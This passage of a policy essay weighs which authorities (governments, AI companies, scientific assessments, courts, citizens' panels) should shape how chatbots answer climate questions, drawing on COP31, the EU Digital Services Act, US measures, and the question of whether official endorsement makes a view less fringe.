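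The initiative launched its Priorities for Action on 13 November 2026 at COP31 in Antalya, where UNESCO presented its study of chatbots that abandon facts under pressure. Global Issues' *COP31* (2026) describes the priorities as guidance to help people get credible climate information from AI. Under the priorities, AI companies should assess how their systems affect climate information and publish the results, according to IANS's *COP31* (2026). They should also disclose how much energy, water and land they use. States should include information integrity in their AI strategies and climate plans.

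The demand for published assessments is useful whatever one thinks of the initiative's politics, because sceptics could examine the assessments too. But "information integrity" is a vague goal. If officials used it only against claims that downplay warming, they would fail to scrutinise exaggerated claims. If they extended it to criticism of climate policy, they would treat a dispute about values as one about facts.

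Writing for the French campaign group QuotaClimat, Fabre (2026) reported in *COP31 : les États s'engagent contre la désinformation climatique* that several countries at COP31 had made new pledges against disinformation, while Saudi Arabia and its allies tried to weaken the role of science in the negotiated texts. The conference ended without agreement on its main political decision, according to a Business Standard report summarised in Semblen's *COP31 UN Climate Summit in Antalya, Türkiye*. Russia and a group of developing countries refused any mention of fossil fuels, and the EU, Britain, Norway and small island states rejected a text that did not call for phasing them out. This dispute was mostly about policy, so it is not evidence that the science is unsettled.

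The EU's Digital Services Act legally requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to public debate and public health. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The act doesn't make false climate claims illegal or prescribe an answer to any climate question. These rules apply to a chatbot if it is part of a platform or search engine the Commission has designated, as Grok is on X, or if the Commission designates the chatbot itself.

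| Measure | Does it bind chatbot companies? | What it means for climate answers |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | No, it directs federal agencies | Removes climate change and misinformation from voluntary guidance |
| US order and 2025 guidance | Only through federal contracts | Truthful and neutral answers, with no mention of climate |
| Energy Department clause | Yes, if they sign a contract that includes it | Accurate answers that don't favour any "viewpoint" |
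| Belém Declaration and COP31 priorities | No | Companies should assess their effect on climate information |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for designated services | Companies must manage risks, but no answer is required |

A company could comply with all of these measures and still state that humans are causing the warming, though none of them clearly requires it to tell the general public so.

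### How each possible authority fails

Governments have the strongest claim to decide climate policy, because voters can remove them, but they are much less reliable on physical facts. Delegates from every government, including the United States, approved the IPCC's 2021 summary. Four years later, the US Energy Department published a report challenging parts of mainstream climate science. If Menton is right about the litigation, US policy could change again in 2029. A chatbot that took its facts from the government would change its answers after elections and give different answers in the United States and France. The political criterion for teaching, which Michael Hand rejected, has the same limit.

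AI companies can correct a chatbot faster than any government could, but they can make it worse just as quickly, as xAI did when it rewrote Grok's instructions. They want to keep customers, and the US government is a large one. A company that softened its chatbot's climate answers to win a contract might never tell its other users. Publishing the rules and system prompts makes such changes easier to notice, but it doesn't give outsiders the power to reverse them.

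Scientific assessments are the best guide to physical questions, because people with the relevant expertise write them and show their evidence. But they can be slow. The IPCC's last full assessment of the physical science dates from 2021, so a chatbot also needs newer research. The bodies that publish assessments can also come under political pressure. Mogensen reports in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* that the National Academy of Sciences took down the climate chapter of its reference manual for judges in August 2026. Trump had called the Academy's climate guidance "biased" and "fraudulent", and dozens of state attorneys general had objected to the chapter in January.

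The Academy's stated reason was that questions about how the chapter was written called for an independent review. The authors had already defended the chapter in February, saying that scientists and judges had reviewed it extensively and that it had met the same standards as the rest of the manual. The review may still find a fault in the process. But the Academy did not say the chapter was wrong about the greenhouse effect, so a chatbot that had cited it would have no reason to change its answer.

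Courts are more independent of elections, and they make each side produce evidence and answer objections. But they decide whether someone has broken the law, often without settling the science. The judges in the endangerment case could reject the repeal because the EPA used the wrong procedure, or uphold it because of how they read the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court is also considering whether federal law prevents communities in Colorado from seeking compensation for climate damage under state law. The ruling won't determine how much damage occurred. Judges also rely on outside experts to explain the science. The Federal Judicial Center, which produces the manual with the Academy, removed the climate chapter in February, six months before the Academy did.

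In public deliberation, a group of ordinary people hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. It is a poor way to find out what is causing global warming, because the participants depend on whichever experts the organisers invite, and the public tends to underestimate how much scientists agree. It is better suited to questions about values. Citizens could reasonably decide some questions that AI companies currently decide themselves, such as whether a chatbot should correct a false claim in a letter it has been asked to edit, or how it should present the arguments about net zero.

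None of these sources should settle every question, but their weaknesses differ, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a conclusion from any one. The IPCC needs government approval, while the National Academies can reach a conclusion their own government dislikes, as they did in 2025. Surveys of individual scientists depend on neither institution. All three support the conclusion that humans are causing the warming, but there is no comparable agreement on how much economic damage it will do.

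When an institution changes its position, a chatbot should look for new evidence behind the change. The IPCC had such evidence when it narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. The Academy removed its chapter without identifying an error in the science. The EPA's futility argument is about what US vehicle rules would achieve, and it could be correct even if greenhouse gases are as harmful as the National Academies say.

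### Does official endorsement make a position less fringe?

One answer is that a government does not decide, because its support does not change how many experts hold a position or what the evidence shows. The Soviet Union made Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics official doctrine in 1948, but he was still wrong about heredity. The AI Action Plan relies on the same principle when it tells US officials to test Chinese models for "Communist Party talking points". Such a test would be pointless if a government's endorsement made a claim reliable.

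A government's endorsement of a claim is evidence for it if the government is more likely to endorse the claim when it is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how the government chose its advisers. Suppose a group of dissenters has a 1% chance of being right, and the government would publish their views 90% of the time if they were right and 80% of the time if they were wrong. Publication then raises the chance that they are right only to about 1.1% (0.009 ÷ 0.801). If a panel whose members initially disagreed had reached the same conclusion, the increase should be much larger. In either case, the arguments in the report are better evidence than the government's decision to publish it.

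The other answer is that a government's endorsement makes a position more important, even if the evidence for it is no stronger. A view that affects national law is no longer marginal in politics. Users will ask about it, and a chatbot can't explain US climate policy without describing it. Wikipedia's rule of giving views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources also supports this answer, since news organisations and journals have covered the Energy Department's report extensively. Official support may also bring funding for research that eventually changes what experts think.

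Both answers are right, because "fringe" can describe a view's scientific support or its place in public life. The Energy Department's report deserves a full description when a user asks about US policy or the report itself, but a short answer about the cause of the warming can leave it out. A chatbot should also treat the report's claims separately, since some were never fringe. For example, it can say that economists disagree about the damage from warming while rejecting a misleading comparison with the heat of the 1930s.

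Official statements that stress the danger deserve the same treatment. A chatbot should report a parliament's declaration of a climate emergency as a political judgement about urgency. The claim that climate change will end humanity by 2030 would still be false if a UN agency endorsed it, though the endorsement would make it more newsworthy.
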